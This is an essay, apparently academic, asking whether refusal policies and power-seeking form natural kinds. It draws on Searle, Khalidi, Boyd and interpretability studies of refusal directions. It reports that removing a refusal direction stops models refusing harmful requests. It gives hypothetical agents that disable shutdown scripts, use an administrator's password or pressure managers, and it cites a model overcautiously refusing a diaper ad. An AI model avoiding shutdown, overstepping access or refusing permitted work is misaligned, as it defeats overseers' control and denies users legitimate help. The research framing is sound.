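The philosopher John Searle described the rules behind institutions with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A printed piece of paper (X) counts as a ten-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Searle called such rules constitutive, because there would be no dollars without them. A speed limit, by contrast, only regulates driving that would happen anyway. OpenAI's rules also fit the formula, since a message asking for detailed steps to build a bomb counts as disallowed in a conversation with one of its models.

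The philosopher Ásta holds that a baseball umpire, in applying the rules, confers the property of being a strike on a pitch by calling it one. The umpire is trying to judge where the ball went, but his call stands even if he gets it wrong. A chatbot similarly confers a status on a request by refusing it. Because a model can refuse a request that the rules allow, "refused" and "disallowed" are different categories.

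Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, asks how far a social category depends on what people think. A recession can happen without anyone having the concept of a recession, and racism existed before anyone had a word for it. Money exists only if people have the concept of money, but they needn't have any thoughts about each particular bill. A ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor is still money. Permanent residency depends on people's thoughts about both the category and each member, because there must be a law about permanent residents and an official must decide that each person qualifies.

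Searle would put more categories in the same group as permanent residents than Khalidi does. He imagines a cocktail party for everyone in Paris that gets out of hand and kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz. Searle says it isn't a war, because something is a war only if people think it is one. Khalidi replies that people can be wrong about whether something is a war. A border fight might last so long that historians rightly call it a war, though neither country did at the time.

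Although a company invented the category "disallowed request", a request can break the company's rules without anyone noticing, the model included, just as the lost bill is money without anyone knowing about it. In this respect "disallowed request" is more like "money" than like "refused request", which needs a verdict in every case. It is more like "permanent resident" in another respect, because what disallowed requests have in common is mostly what the rule-makers wrote down. Khalidi thinks this second respect matters more for natural kinds.

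Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that people who create institutional kinds cannot be ignorant or wrong about them in some of the ways they can be about natural kinds. OpenAI could hardly discover that bomb instructions had been allowed all along, as chemists could discover that they had been wrong about what gold is. But the people who write rules can still write ambiguous ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists ambiguities among the reasons for revising its rules, because different reasonable readings lead to different behaviour.

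### Disallowed requests and harmful ones

"Request likely to cause harm" is a different category that doesn't depend on any policy. A request whose answer would help someone poison a neighbour is dangerous even if no company has written a rule against it. Recessions are similar, since an economy can be in one even if nobody has defined the term.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October 2025, divides disallowed content into three groups:

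- Prohibited content is forbidden in all circumstances. The only example is sexual content involving minors.
- Restricted content includes detailed instructions for making weapons and private information about people. A model may sometimes transform such content if the user supplies it, but may not produce it otherwise.
- Sensitive content, such as erotica and extreme gore, is acceptable in some contexts, including scientific and artistic ones.

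Rules can therefore allow a paragraph as a translation and disallow the same paragraph as an answer, although a reader could misuse it equally well in either case.

Political persuasion, a borderline case, shows how much the two categories can differ. OpenAI lets its models write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but not a message designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father of two who is thinking of voting for a candidate asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but may not tailor the persuasion to him.

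If the man is telling the truth, tailored arguments would probably do him little harm, and he asked for them. OpenAI restricts them because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who send such a message describe themselves and the other five describe someone else. Their messages look the same to the model, so a rule that stops the five also restricts the 95.

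The table compares OpenAI's rules with a rough judgement of the risk in each case.

| Request | OpenAI's rules, October 2025 | Likely to cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign speech for a general audience | Allowed | Usually not |
| A voter asks for arguments tailored to himself | General arguments only | Unlikely if he is honest |
| A letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to change his vote | Disallowed | Possibly, for the neighbour |
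| A shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for | Allowed, without detailed instructions | Only if the "shopkeeper" is a thief |
| Tips for getting away with shoplifting | Disallowed | Yes, though the harm may be small |
| A business plan for a tobacco company | Allowed | Yes, if the company succeeds |

The tobacco company could kill more people than any shoplifter, but OpenAI wants its models to write the plan without asking the user to justify it ethically. OpenAI values intellectual freedom as well as preventing harm. It also accepts that a thief could misuse advice meant for shopkeepers, because withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical. It treats such cases as misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by the model, and can punish those people by acting against their accounts.

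Some of the rules also have purposes other than preventing harm. One of OpenAI's three goals for the Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate", and its models must comply with the law wherever people use them. A new law could make a request disallowed in one country, even if answering it would be as harmless as before.

A researcher who labels requests by whether a policy disallows them shouldn't call the result a dataset of harmful requests. The tobacco plan would count as harmless, and the honest voter's request might count as harmful. A probe trained on these labels could learn to detect what OpenAI forbids and still be bad at detecting what would hurt people.

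Labelling by harm would have its own problems. Making a bomb, publishing a home address and copying song lyrics harm people in different ways, so "harmful request" may be like Griffiths's example of vitamins, a clearly defined category with little more to discover about its members in general. People also disagree about what counts as harm, for example whether erotica harms the adults who read it, so their values affect the category's boundary even though no company's policy fixes it.

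### How the boundaries move

The first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included the rule "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By October 2025, the corresponding rule covered erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, and extreme gore, except in contexts where such content is appropriate. OpenAI adds that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore for adults. The pressure to move this boundary came from customer demand and required no new discovery about erotica.

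A revision of 18 December 2025 tightened the rules for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it added a section of principles for conversations with them, under which a model should refuse, among other things, to take part in sexualised or violent immersive role-play.

It is less clear how much this changed in practice. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* presents the principles as consistent with its earlier work on teen safety, so the revision may partly record what the company was already doing. Khalidi describes a similar case in ancient Athens, where a constitution formalised the status of metics, or resident foreigners, in 508/7 BCE. Before then, metics probably already traded, served in the army and took no part in politics. So a rule may record an existing pattern or create a new one, and the date of the rule doesn't show which.

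Revisions also affect how well models appear to behave. OpenAI has measured how well its successive models comply with the Model Spec, and thinks newer models really are better aligned. But it attributes a small part of the difference to judging older models by more recent policies, which can make a reply a violation years after the model wrote it.

Two companies need not divide requests in the same way. American and British butchers cut up a cow differently, and Khalidi uses their diagrams to illustrate the view that our categories reflect our own purposes. But a cow has joints, and butchering it is harder if the butcher ignores them. The comparable question for harm categories is whether some boundaries are easier than others for a model to learn and apply to new cases.

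### Do models react to being classified?

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that social categories differ from natural ones because of looping effects. People learn how others classify them and change their behaviour or their view of themselves, and the category then has to change to fit them. For example, if a school labels pupils as gifted, they may start to study harder, and teachers may come to see hard work as a sign of giftedness. Gold, by contrast, doesn't change its behaviour when chemists classify it. Hacking therefore doubted that nature, rather than people, defines social categories.

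In his 1991 reply to Hacking, Boyd argues that classification changes things only through ordinary causes. He adds that present classifications can't change the past, so the way historians now classify events doesn't affect what those events were like. He also thinks that anyone who believes looping makes social knowledge impossible has a heavy burden of proof. They would have to say, for instance, that looping undermines every generalisation about how unemployment affects wages.

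Boyd's reply answers the claim that looping makes social kinds unreal, but looping can still make findings go out of date. A psychologist who studied gifted pupils before the label affected their habits might have found something that was true then but no longer is.

OpenAI's rules and its models shape each other in a loop of this sort. OpenAI trains models towards the Model Spec, which it usually writes to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, the company may change either the behaviour or the text. For example, earlier models needed a rule to show their working before answering hard calculations, but newer ones learn to do this through reinforcement learning. In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance meant for pre-reasoning models.

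This loop differs from Hacking's in two ways. First, a pupil has to find out about the label, or at least notice that teachers treat her differently, whereas training can change a model's weights even if the model represents nothing about how anyone classifies it. Second, the loop runs mainly from one model to the next. OpenAI tells each model to follow the version of the Model Spec it was trained on and to ignore earlier and later versions. Researchers can keep a copy of an old model and compare it with its successor, which is impossible with a pupil. Boyd's point about the past also applies, because a new rule doesn't alter the weights of a model that is no longer in training.

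Models might also learn from public discussion of the rules. If pretraining text contains thousands of complaints that chatbots refuse a certain kind of question, a model might become more likely to refuse those questions, whatever the current policy is. A developer could test this by pretraining two copies of a model, one with these complaints and one without, and comparing their refusals before any safety training.

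The people who write requests fit Hacking's original idea better, since they can read the rules and adapt to them. A thief who learns that a chatbot won't give shoplifting tips can pose as a shopkeeper. If many thieves do this, more dangerous requests will look innocent. A filter that detected bad requests by their wording last year may miss many of them this year, even if neither the rule nor the model has changed.

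### Can a decision create a natural kind?

The simplest argument that it can't goes as follows:

1. People created the category "disallowed request" by decision.
2. The category therefore depends on human minds.
3. Natural kinds don't depend on human minds.
4. "Disallowed request" is therefore not a natural kind.

Khalidi rejects the third step. Chemists made polyethylene and breeders produced dogs, but both are as real as anything else. A defender of the argument could reply that minds only caused these things to exist, and that polyethylene could in principle have formed without anyone's help. But beliefs and pains couldn't exist without minds, and most people consider them real. Khalidi compares them to tigers, which couldn't exist without life, though nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that tigers are a real kind.

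Recessions are a clear counterexample to the third step. They depend on people working, trading and borrowing. But when demand falls across an economy, economists can expect unemployment to rise whether or not anyone has declared a recession. Recessions are a weaker counterexample to the claim that a decision can't create a natural kind, because nobody creates a recession by writing a definition.

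Money is a closer comparison, since governments decide what counts as legal currency. But a government can't decide how its currency will work. If it made coins out of ice in a hot country, they would melt before anyone could save them. Gresham's law, if true, also holds whatever the government prefers. Generalisations about money depend on how people use it and what it is made of, as well as on the rules.

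"Disallowed request" depends on rules more completely than money does. Khalidi has a better objection to counting such categories as natural kinds than that they depend on minds. The properties of a natural kind go together because of causes, but a rule can link any properties. If a legislature required every permanent resident to be able to swim 100 metres underwater, permanent residents would be excellent swimmers, but sociologists would have no reason to investigate why. The fact that requests for bomb instructions are disallowed is equally uninformative, because OpenAI wrote it into the category.

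Khalidi allows that a category can start as a product of rules and acquire causal links later. If most permanent residents of a country turn out to live in cities, that is a discovery, because no law requires it. He cites figures showing that nearly all of the about 1.8 million immigrants who arrived in Canada in the 1990s settled in one of 27 metropolitan areas.

Legal status may not explain the pattern in this example. Immigrants may move to cities for jobs and relatives, and might do so under any immigration law. "Immigrant" would then be the useful category for predicting where people live, and "permanent resident" would predict it only because the two groups overlap. A sociologist could test this when the law changes who qualifies. If people who gain the status move to cities afterwards, and similar people who don't gain it stay where they are, the status probably makes a difference.

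"Disallowed request" has the same problem. Many disallowed requests share features that don't come from any policy, such as mentioning weapons or an intended victim, so a researcher may find a regularity that belongs to violent language instead. Requests whose status has changed are more informative. OpenAI could train one copy of a model on a rule that covers violent role-play with teenagers and another on a rule that doesn't, then test both on requests that resemble the newly disallowed ones but were not in the training data. If the copies differ only on requests like those they were trained on, the model has learned a list. If they also differ on requests that share only their status under the rule, a company's decision has produced a category that supports predictions about the model.

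## Whether training turns a refusal policy into a kind inside the model

A list of disallowed requests is only a rule until a developer trains a model on it. Training changes the model's weights, and disallowed requests may then have more in common than their place on the list. The argument that training makes the list a natural kind has four steps:

1. On Boyd's theory, the members of a natural kind share a cluster of properties, and some cause keeps the cluster together.
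2. Developers train a model to refuse every sort of request that their policy disallows. Disallowed requests then share several effects on the model, such as the activations they produce and the wording of the reply.
3. The weights keep these effects together in every conversation after training ends.
4. "Disallowed request" is therefore a natural kind for models trained on the policy, even if the list was arbitrary to begin with.

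Allergens show how a category can be a kind relative to one system. Birch pollen and cat hair have little in common, but the immune system of a person allergic to both releases histamine in response to each. If an antihistamine relieves the person's sneezing near birch trees, a doctor can expect it to help near cats.

A disallowed request is still disallowed if the model answers it, so a developer has to find out whether the model refuses disallowed requests unlike those in its training data. This answers a critic who could say that the shared effects are trivial because the developer put them there, just as good swimming is trivial among residents who had to pass a swimming test.

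### What a model might learn instead

The argument assumes that the model learns the policy's boundary. Training strengthens the right responses to the training examples, but a model can produce those responses using any feature that separates the examples, including one that doesn't match the policy in other cases. Similarly, many people with a birch pollen allergy also react to apples, because a protein in apples resembles one in the pollen.

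*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes such a mistake in SafeLM, a model whose safety training began during pretraining. SafeLM refused to design an advertisement for diapers, saying that it wouldn't help with anything about children's products. Its developers presumably wanted to protect children, but the model seems to have learned to avoid a topic.

If a model learns a proxy for its refusal policy, the proxy is most likely apparent harm, because most disallowed requests sound harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked a model how to erase evidence from a crime scene, and it refused, citing safety. When they asked how to "get rid of the stuff at the place before they come", it asked for clarification. That was sensible, since the user might have been planning a surprise party, but the different replies show how much the model's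 response depends on explicit words.

Another objection is that models refuse some requests before any safety training. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Connor Kissane and others, who found substantial refusal in models that had only been pretrained. Safety training might then strengthen a tendency the model learned from human writing, and the boundary between requests it refuses and requests it answers would partly reflect distinctions people made long before the company wrote its policy.

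How much of the habit carries over from pretraining probably varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the direction separating refused from answered requests in OLMo-3, an open model, before and after the training that follows pretraining. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155, compared with about 0.01 by chance, or at most about 0.07 if the baseline allows for how activations are concentrated. It stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 saved copies from late in pretraining. Refusal in this model therefore had a weak forerunner in pretraining but was mostly new.

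This objection doesn't defeat the argument, because Boyd allows a kind to have several causes. But it makes the resulting category less likely to match the policy's boundary exactly.

### The single direction and its possible source

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in many chat models. Removing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A defender of the argument could say that this direction is the common cause that training produced.

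Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests a more ordinary explanation for why refusal is concentrated in so few directions. Developers often write example refusals that all begin alike, for instance with "I'm sorry". For each example, training pushes the model's final activation towards the output weights for the refusal's first token, and away from the weights for the tokens the model currently expects:

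push = w(first token) − average w(expected tokens)

If every refusal starts with the same token, the first term is always the same, so the pushes point in similar directions. Labunets measures the spread of the targets as 1 divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening. This equals 1 if all refusals open alike, and 4 if they are divided equally among four openings. In a small OLMo-2 model, the changes this training signal would cause partly matched the refusal direction, and more varied openings were associated with more spread-out changes.

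This supports the claim that training helps cause the cluster. But it also suggests that the requests may cluster because the model replies to them in the same way, rather than because they are alike. If a developer trained a model to answer questions about cheese, tennis and tax with the same opening words, those questions might also share a direction.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers usually find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmless ones that it answered. The two sets differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the direction could represent either or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by using harmful requests that the model wrongly answered and harmless ones that it wrongly refused.

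They recorded activations in three models from the Llama and Qwen families at the end of the user's message and again a few tokens later, after the markers that chat software adds to show where the message stops. At the end of the message, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it refused resembled those for other harmless ones. After the markers, activations instead clustered by whether the model refused the request.

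Joad and colleagues also took activations just before the reply, but they got a different result in Gemma-2-9B. The direction separating wrongly refused harmless requests from answered ones had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction. Both directions were fairly stable when the researchers recalculated them from other examples, so noise can't explain the low cosine. In Gemma, the usual refusal direction may largely represent harm.

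Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness direction affects a model's judgement. They took harmless questions, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked the models whether each prompt could cause harm. The right answer is no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to make the models say yes, while adding the refusal direction still produced "No". When Reblitz-Richardson repeated this test, the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in a Qwen model and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, however, it reversed none when steering used the same strength as a random comparison direction, so the causal evidence is stronger for some models than for others.

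How closely the two directions align depends heavily on where researchers measure them. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's message and the refusal direction later in the text. When both directions came from the end of the message, the cosine was 0.977, but a high value was nearly guaranteed because the comparisons used to find the directions shared examples. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

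If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, training it on a refusal policy could change either representation or the connection between them. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. This fits the comparison with allergies, in which different substances set off a similar reaction. But what sets off refusal seems to vary between models.

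Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of closely matched requests. The experiment copied part of the activations from one request into the other and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. Copying 16 directions that represent moral content reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on the model's moral judgements, but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction did at least as well for refusal, at 33 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral content reproduced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal, compared with 59 per cent for harm alone. With so few pairs, the difference between judgement and refusal in OLMo-3 is uncertain. If it is real, OLMo-3 refuses mainly in response to signs of harm, while Llama responds to a wider range of moral content. The experiments didn't separate what a company disallows from what is harmful or wrong, so neither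 finding is about the policy itself.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. Joad and colleagues calculated directions for eleven categories of request that Gemma-2-9B should not simply fulfil. Some of these requests were unsafe, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. Others lacked necessary information, treated the model as a person, or asked for something it couldn't do, such as transcribing a recording.

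Two directions calculated from different examples of the same category typically had a cosine of at least 0.95. Directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, though these ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Safety refusals formed one group, and refusals over missing ability or information formed another. For example, the direction for hate speech had a cosine of 0.92 with the direction for help with crimes, but only 0.42 with the direction for incomplete requests.

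To see what a cosine of 0.5 could mean, suppose that two directions of length 1 share a component s, and that each also has a component of its own, p or q. If s, p and q are at right angles to one another, all their products with each other are zero, so

cos = (s + p) · (s + q) = |s|²

A cosine of 0.5 then means that the shared component accounts for half of each direction's squared length, as with (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), where the first coordinate is the shared component. As calculated earlier, only a quarter of one direction's squared length lies along the other, because the other direction also includes a component that the two don't share.

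The shared component may have nothing to do with refusal. For ten of the eleven categories, Joad and colleagues drew benign prompts from the same pool and subtracted their average activation from the category's average. Suppose that the averages for two categories, a and b, and the average for the benign prompts, c, are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The directions are a − c and b − c. Their dot product is |c|² = 1 and each has a squared length of 2, so their cosine is 0.5. Two categories with nothing in common would therefore look like a typical pair in this study. The division into two groups is better evidence, because a shared baseline can't explain why some pairs are much closer than others.

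Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, gave each kind of refusal its own baseline. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In one set, for example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for a real person's private number. The other two prompts, the baselines, changed the target so that the model could answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. This is stronger evidence of a shared component, although the two baselines also resembled each other, which may have raised the figures.

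Son and colleagues add that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along the line halfway between the two, and conclude that the shared part dominates. This figure adds no evidence beyond the cosine, because it follows from the cosine. For two directions of length 1, it equals √((1 + cos)/2), which is 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70. The formula gives 0.71 even for two directions at right angles.

In Son and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50. The cosines don't show this difference. Son and colleagues propose that a shared process first commits the model to refusing and that later layers specify the reason. The early signal might instead indicate only that something is wrong with the request,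 with the decision to refuse coming later.

Either way, much of what refusals share isn't specific to a safety policy. No safety rule forbids looking up a person who doesn't exist, so the common component fits "request that the model declines" better than "disallowed request".

### Similar rates and different reasons

Joad and colleagues also steered three models with each of the eleven directions, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Each model had refused half of these prompts before steering. With most directions, the steered models refused at least 85 per cent of each set. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals of harmful prompts only to 65 per cent in Llama and left them at 50 per cent in Qwen.

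The refusal rates are similar partly because the steering was strong, since the rates can't differ much once a model refuses almost everything. When the researchers steered Gemma less strongly, the direction for help with crimes made it refuse every benign prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47 per cent. They acknowledge that the rates become nearly identical as steering gets stronger.

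The reasons in the steered models' refusals also differed. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering with a safety direction produced the answer that stealing was wrong. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced the answer that it was an AI and wasn't capable of stealing.

Joad and colleagues explain this mixture of similarity and difference with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that were most often active for refused requests compared with answered ones. Any two lists from the same layer shared between 731 and 977 features. Features found in only a few lists tended to match particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of features and add more specific ones.

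The size of this core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues count about 880 features common to all eleven lists, which can't be right, because some pairs of lists share fewer than 880. The lists are also long, given that an autoencoder of this sort typically has only about 90 features active at once, so many of the shared features may contribute little to refusal.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed how a model worded its refusals, usually without stopping it from refusing. They compared requests for harmful content with requests about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the two kinds of request had a cosine similarity of 0.25. When they added the harmful-content direction to requests about the model, words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random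 directions produced at most 2.16. In one case, when asked for its safety guidelines, the model originally introduced itself as Gemma, but after steering it said it couldn't provide information that might harm others.

The opposite intervention raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens in refusals of harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova call this effect about ten times weaker, but the increase was 2.5, compared with 7.8 for the other intervention, a ratio of about three. The two word lists also differ, so the comparison is rough.

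A company may forbid the model to answer requests about its system prompt even though the answers would rarely hurt anyone. If training had made "disallowed" a single category inside the model, we might expect the direction for these requests to align more closely with the direction for harmful ones than the measured cosine of 0.25. This is only weak evidence against a single category, since each direction came from only ten prompts per category and Gemma's developers may have had no rule about system prompts.

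Training does seem to make refusal a cluster inside the model, then, but that cluster doesn't match the refusal policy. It includes refusals over missing knowledge, which the policy doesn't cover, and it may leave out disallowed requests that don't look harmful. Refusal is a reasonable candidate for a natural kind on Boyd's theory, at least within one model, but nobody has shown the same for "disallowed request".

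### Separating the policy from its proxies

To find out whether a model has learned the policy itself, researchers need to test it on requests where the policy and its proxies call for different responses. The table shows what three models trained on OpenAI's rules would do if each had learned something different.

| Request | Model that learned the policy | Model that judges harm | Model that reacts to alarming words |
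|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a bomb | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| How to kill the lights in a room | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| An honest voter wants arguments tailored to himself | Gives general arguments only | Tailors the arguments | Tailors the arguments |
| A business plan for a tobacco company | Writes it | Refuses | Writes it |

All three models refuse the bomb request, so a test of such requests can't tell them apart. The voter and tobacco company cases are more informative, but OpenAI's published rules discuss both, and a model may have learned those examples individually. Researchers should therefore write new cases that the same rules cover.

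The same design works for activations. Suppose that the first entry of an activation is 1 for harmful requests and the second is 1 for disallowed ones, and that both are otherwise 0. In a typical dataset, the harmful requests are disallowed, at (1, 1), and the harmless ones are allowed, at (0, 0), so the direction between them, (1, 1), mixes harm with policy. If researchers compare only harmless requests, the disallowed ones are at (0, 1) and the allowed ones at (0, 0), so the direction is (0, 1). A probe using this direction should also separate disallowed from allowed requests among the harmful ones. If the model doesn't represent the policy, the second entry will always be 0, and a probe trained on the harmless requests should do no better than chance on the harmful ones. The requests would have to cover many topics, or the probe might learn to detect a topic such as politics instead.

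*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) offers a way to find more test cases. For each of 45 categories of harm, it prompts a model to state in testable terms when it refuses, when it complies and whether phrasing matters. Researchers could write requests that fall just inside and just outside each condition, then compare the model's behaviour with both its own account and the developer's policy. A correct account alone wouldn't show that the model follows the policy, since the model might repeat what it has learned about its developer while refusing requests because they contain alarming words.

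Researchers could also compare models before and after a revision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Developers trained one to refuse and the other to focus on whether its output is safe. If disallowed requests still formed a group in the second version, the group would not just be a product of learning to say "I'm sorry". But the two versions differ mainly in how they are meant to respond, so comparing them can't show whether a model's boundary moves when a company changes which requests it disallows.

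To test whether a model has learned a refusal policy, a developer could take a model trained to refuse all erotica, change the rule to allow it for adults, and retrain the model on a few examples. If the model then wrote erotica for teenagers too, it would have learned something about the topic but not the rule. If it complied with many new requests from adults and still refused teenagers, that would be good evidence that it had learned the policy. The developer should also test unrelated disallowed requests, in case retraining had made the model less likely to refuse in general.

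For comparison, a developer could train another copy of the model to refuse questions on an arbitrary list of topics, such as lighthouses, left-handed tennis players and recipes with cumin, then test whether changing how the model treats one topic also changes how it treats the others. If it does, training could turn almost any list into a category that supports predictions about the model. If changes carry over only within real policy categories, the model is probably relying on similarities that existed before anyone wrote the policy.

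## Whether power-seeking is one kind

Power-seeking, unlike the category of disallowed requests, is not defined by company policy. AI safety researchers group power-seeking behaviours together because power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all pursue it. If they are right, the category is united by the usefulness of power, which doesn't depend on any rule or on how a particular model works.

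### What the term covers

Suppose that a company asks an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer as well as write text, to book its employees' travel as cheaply as possible. Researchers might describe any of these as power-seeking:

- acquiring resources, if the agent rents extra computers to search for fares
- avoiding shutdown, if it disables a script that would switch it off at midnight
- gaining access, if it finds and uses an administrator's password
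- influencing people, if it persuades a manager to drop a spending rule
- valuing power for itself, if it goes on collecting passwords after it has booked every trip

An agent that rents computers only to find fares should stop renting them once it has the fares, but an agent that values passwords for their own sake has no such reason to stop. The same remedy may therefore not work on both.

The idea that unites these behaviours is older than language models. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies to protect themselves, acquire resources and protect their goals from modification.

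Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent has to resist. People with many different goals file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody has a drive to file them. Bostrom instead proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of achieving their goals, across a wide range of goals and situations. Survival is one example, though a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on.

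Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom made much explicit use of the concept of power, but later writers did. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* how the concept covers the earlier lists. An agent that still exists has at least some power to pursue its goals, and resources, information and better reasoning all give it more.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a narrower category. It covers systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and gain or keep power in ways nobody intended because of problems with their objectives. It would exclude an agent that disables a shutdown script out of habit and one that rents computers with the company's permission. The second exclusion means that the boundary depends partly on what the designers intended.

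### The formal case for unity

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal idea into mathematics. They treat an agent's situation as a set of states that it can move between, with a reward for being in each. Its power in a state is roughly the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

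R(s) is the reward for the current state s, and the agent can no longer affect that reward. V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, when each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The average runs over reward functions, each of which represents a possible goal. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

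Consider an agent at a fork. One branch leads to a junction where it can choose among three end states, and the other leads to a single end state, in which it is shut down. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters. If that state has reward m, the total from the junction is

V(s) = R(s) + γm + γ²m + … = R(s) + γm / (1 − γ)

Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by the fraction leaves m, so the power of each branch is the average reward of its best end state.

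Suppose the four rewards are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so an agent with a random goal takes the larger branch, which has three of the four, with probability 3/4. The chance that all three rewards on that branch are below x is x³, so the highest of them averages 1 minus the area under x³ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The reward for shutdown averages only 1/2, so the larger branch offers more power.

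The result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders, and the highest reward lands on the larger branch in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. Roughly, if one branch contains a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

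The best argument that power-seeking is one kind is that avoiding shutdown, finding a password and acquiring money all usually let an agent reach more outcomes afterwards, so one theorem could explain all three. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies at once can reach only the "game over" screen. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring.

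But the theorem also covers behaviour that nobody worries about. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Keeping options open is a wider category than power-seeking, and facts about the wider category may not help much to predict the dangerous cases.

The proofs also make the strong assumptions that the agent behaves optimally, knows which state it is in, and maximises rewards attached to a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones. They conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

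### Which behaviours does the argument support?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis by asking what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to earn it, because trying takes time and will probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources.

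Random desires favoured only three sorts of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve the agent's desires, and those that allow more choices later. The reasons for the last two are closely related. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change its desires so that it will choose a. It may also care whether its desires change, so there are three possible outcomes, two of which involve keeping them. If the values it places on these outcomes are independent and drawn from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best outcome is one where it keeps its desires. As at the fork, the choice that leaves more outcomes available is more likely to lead to the best one.

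However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, is also in doubt.

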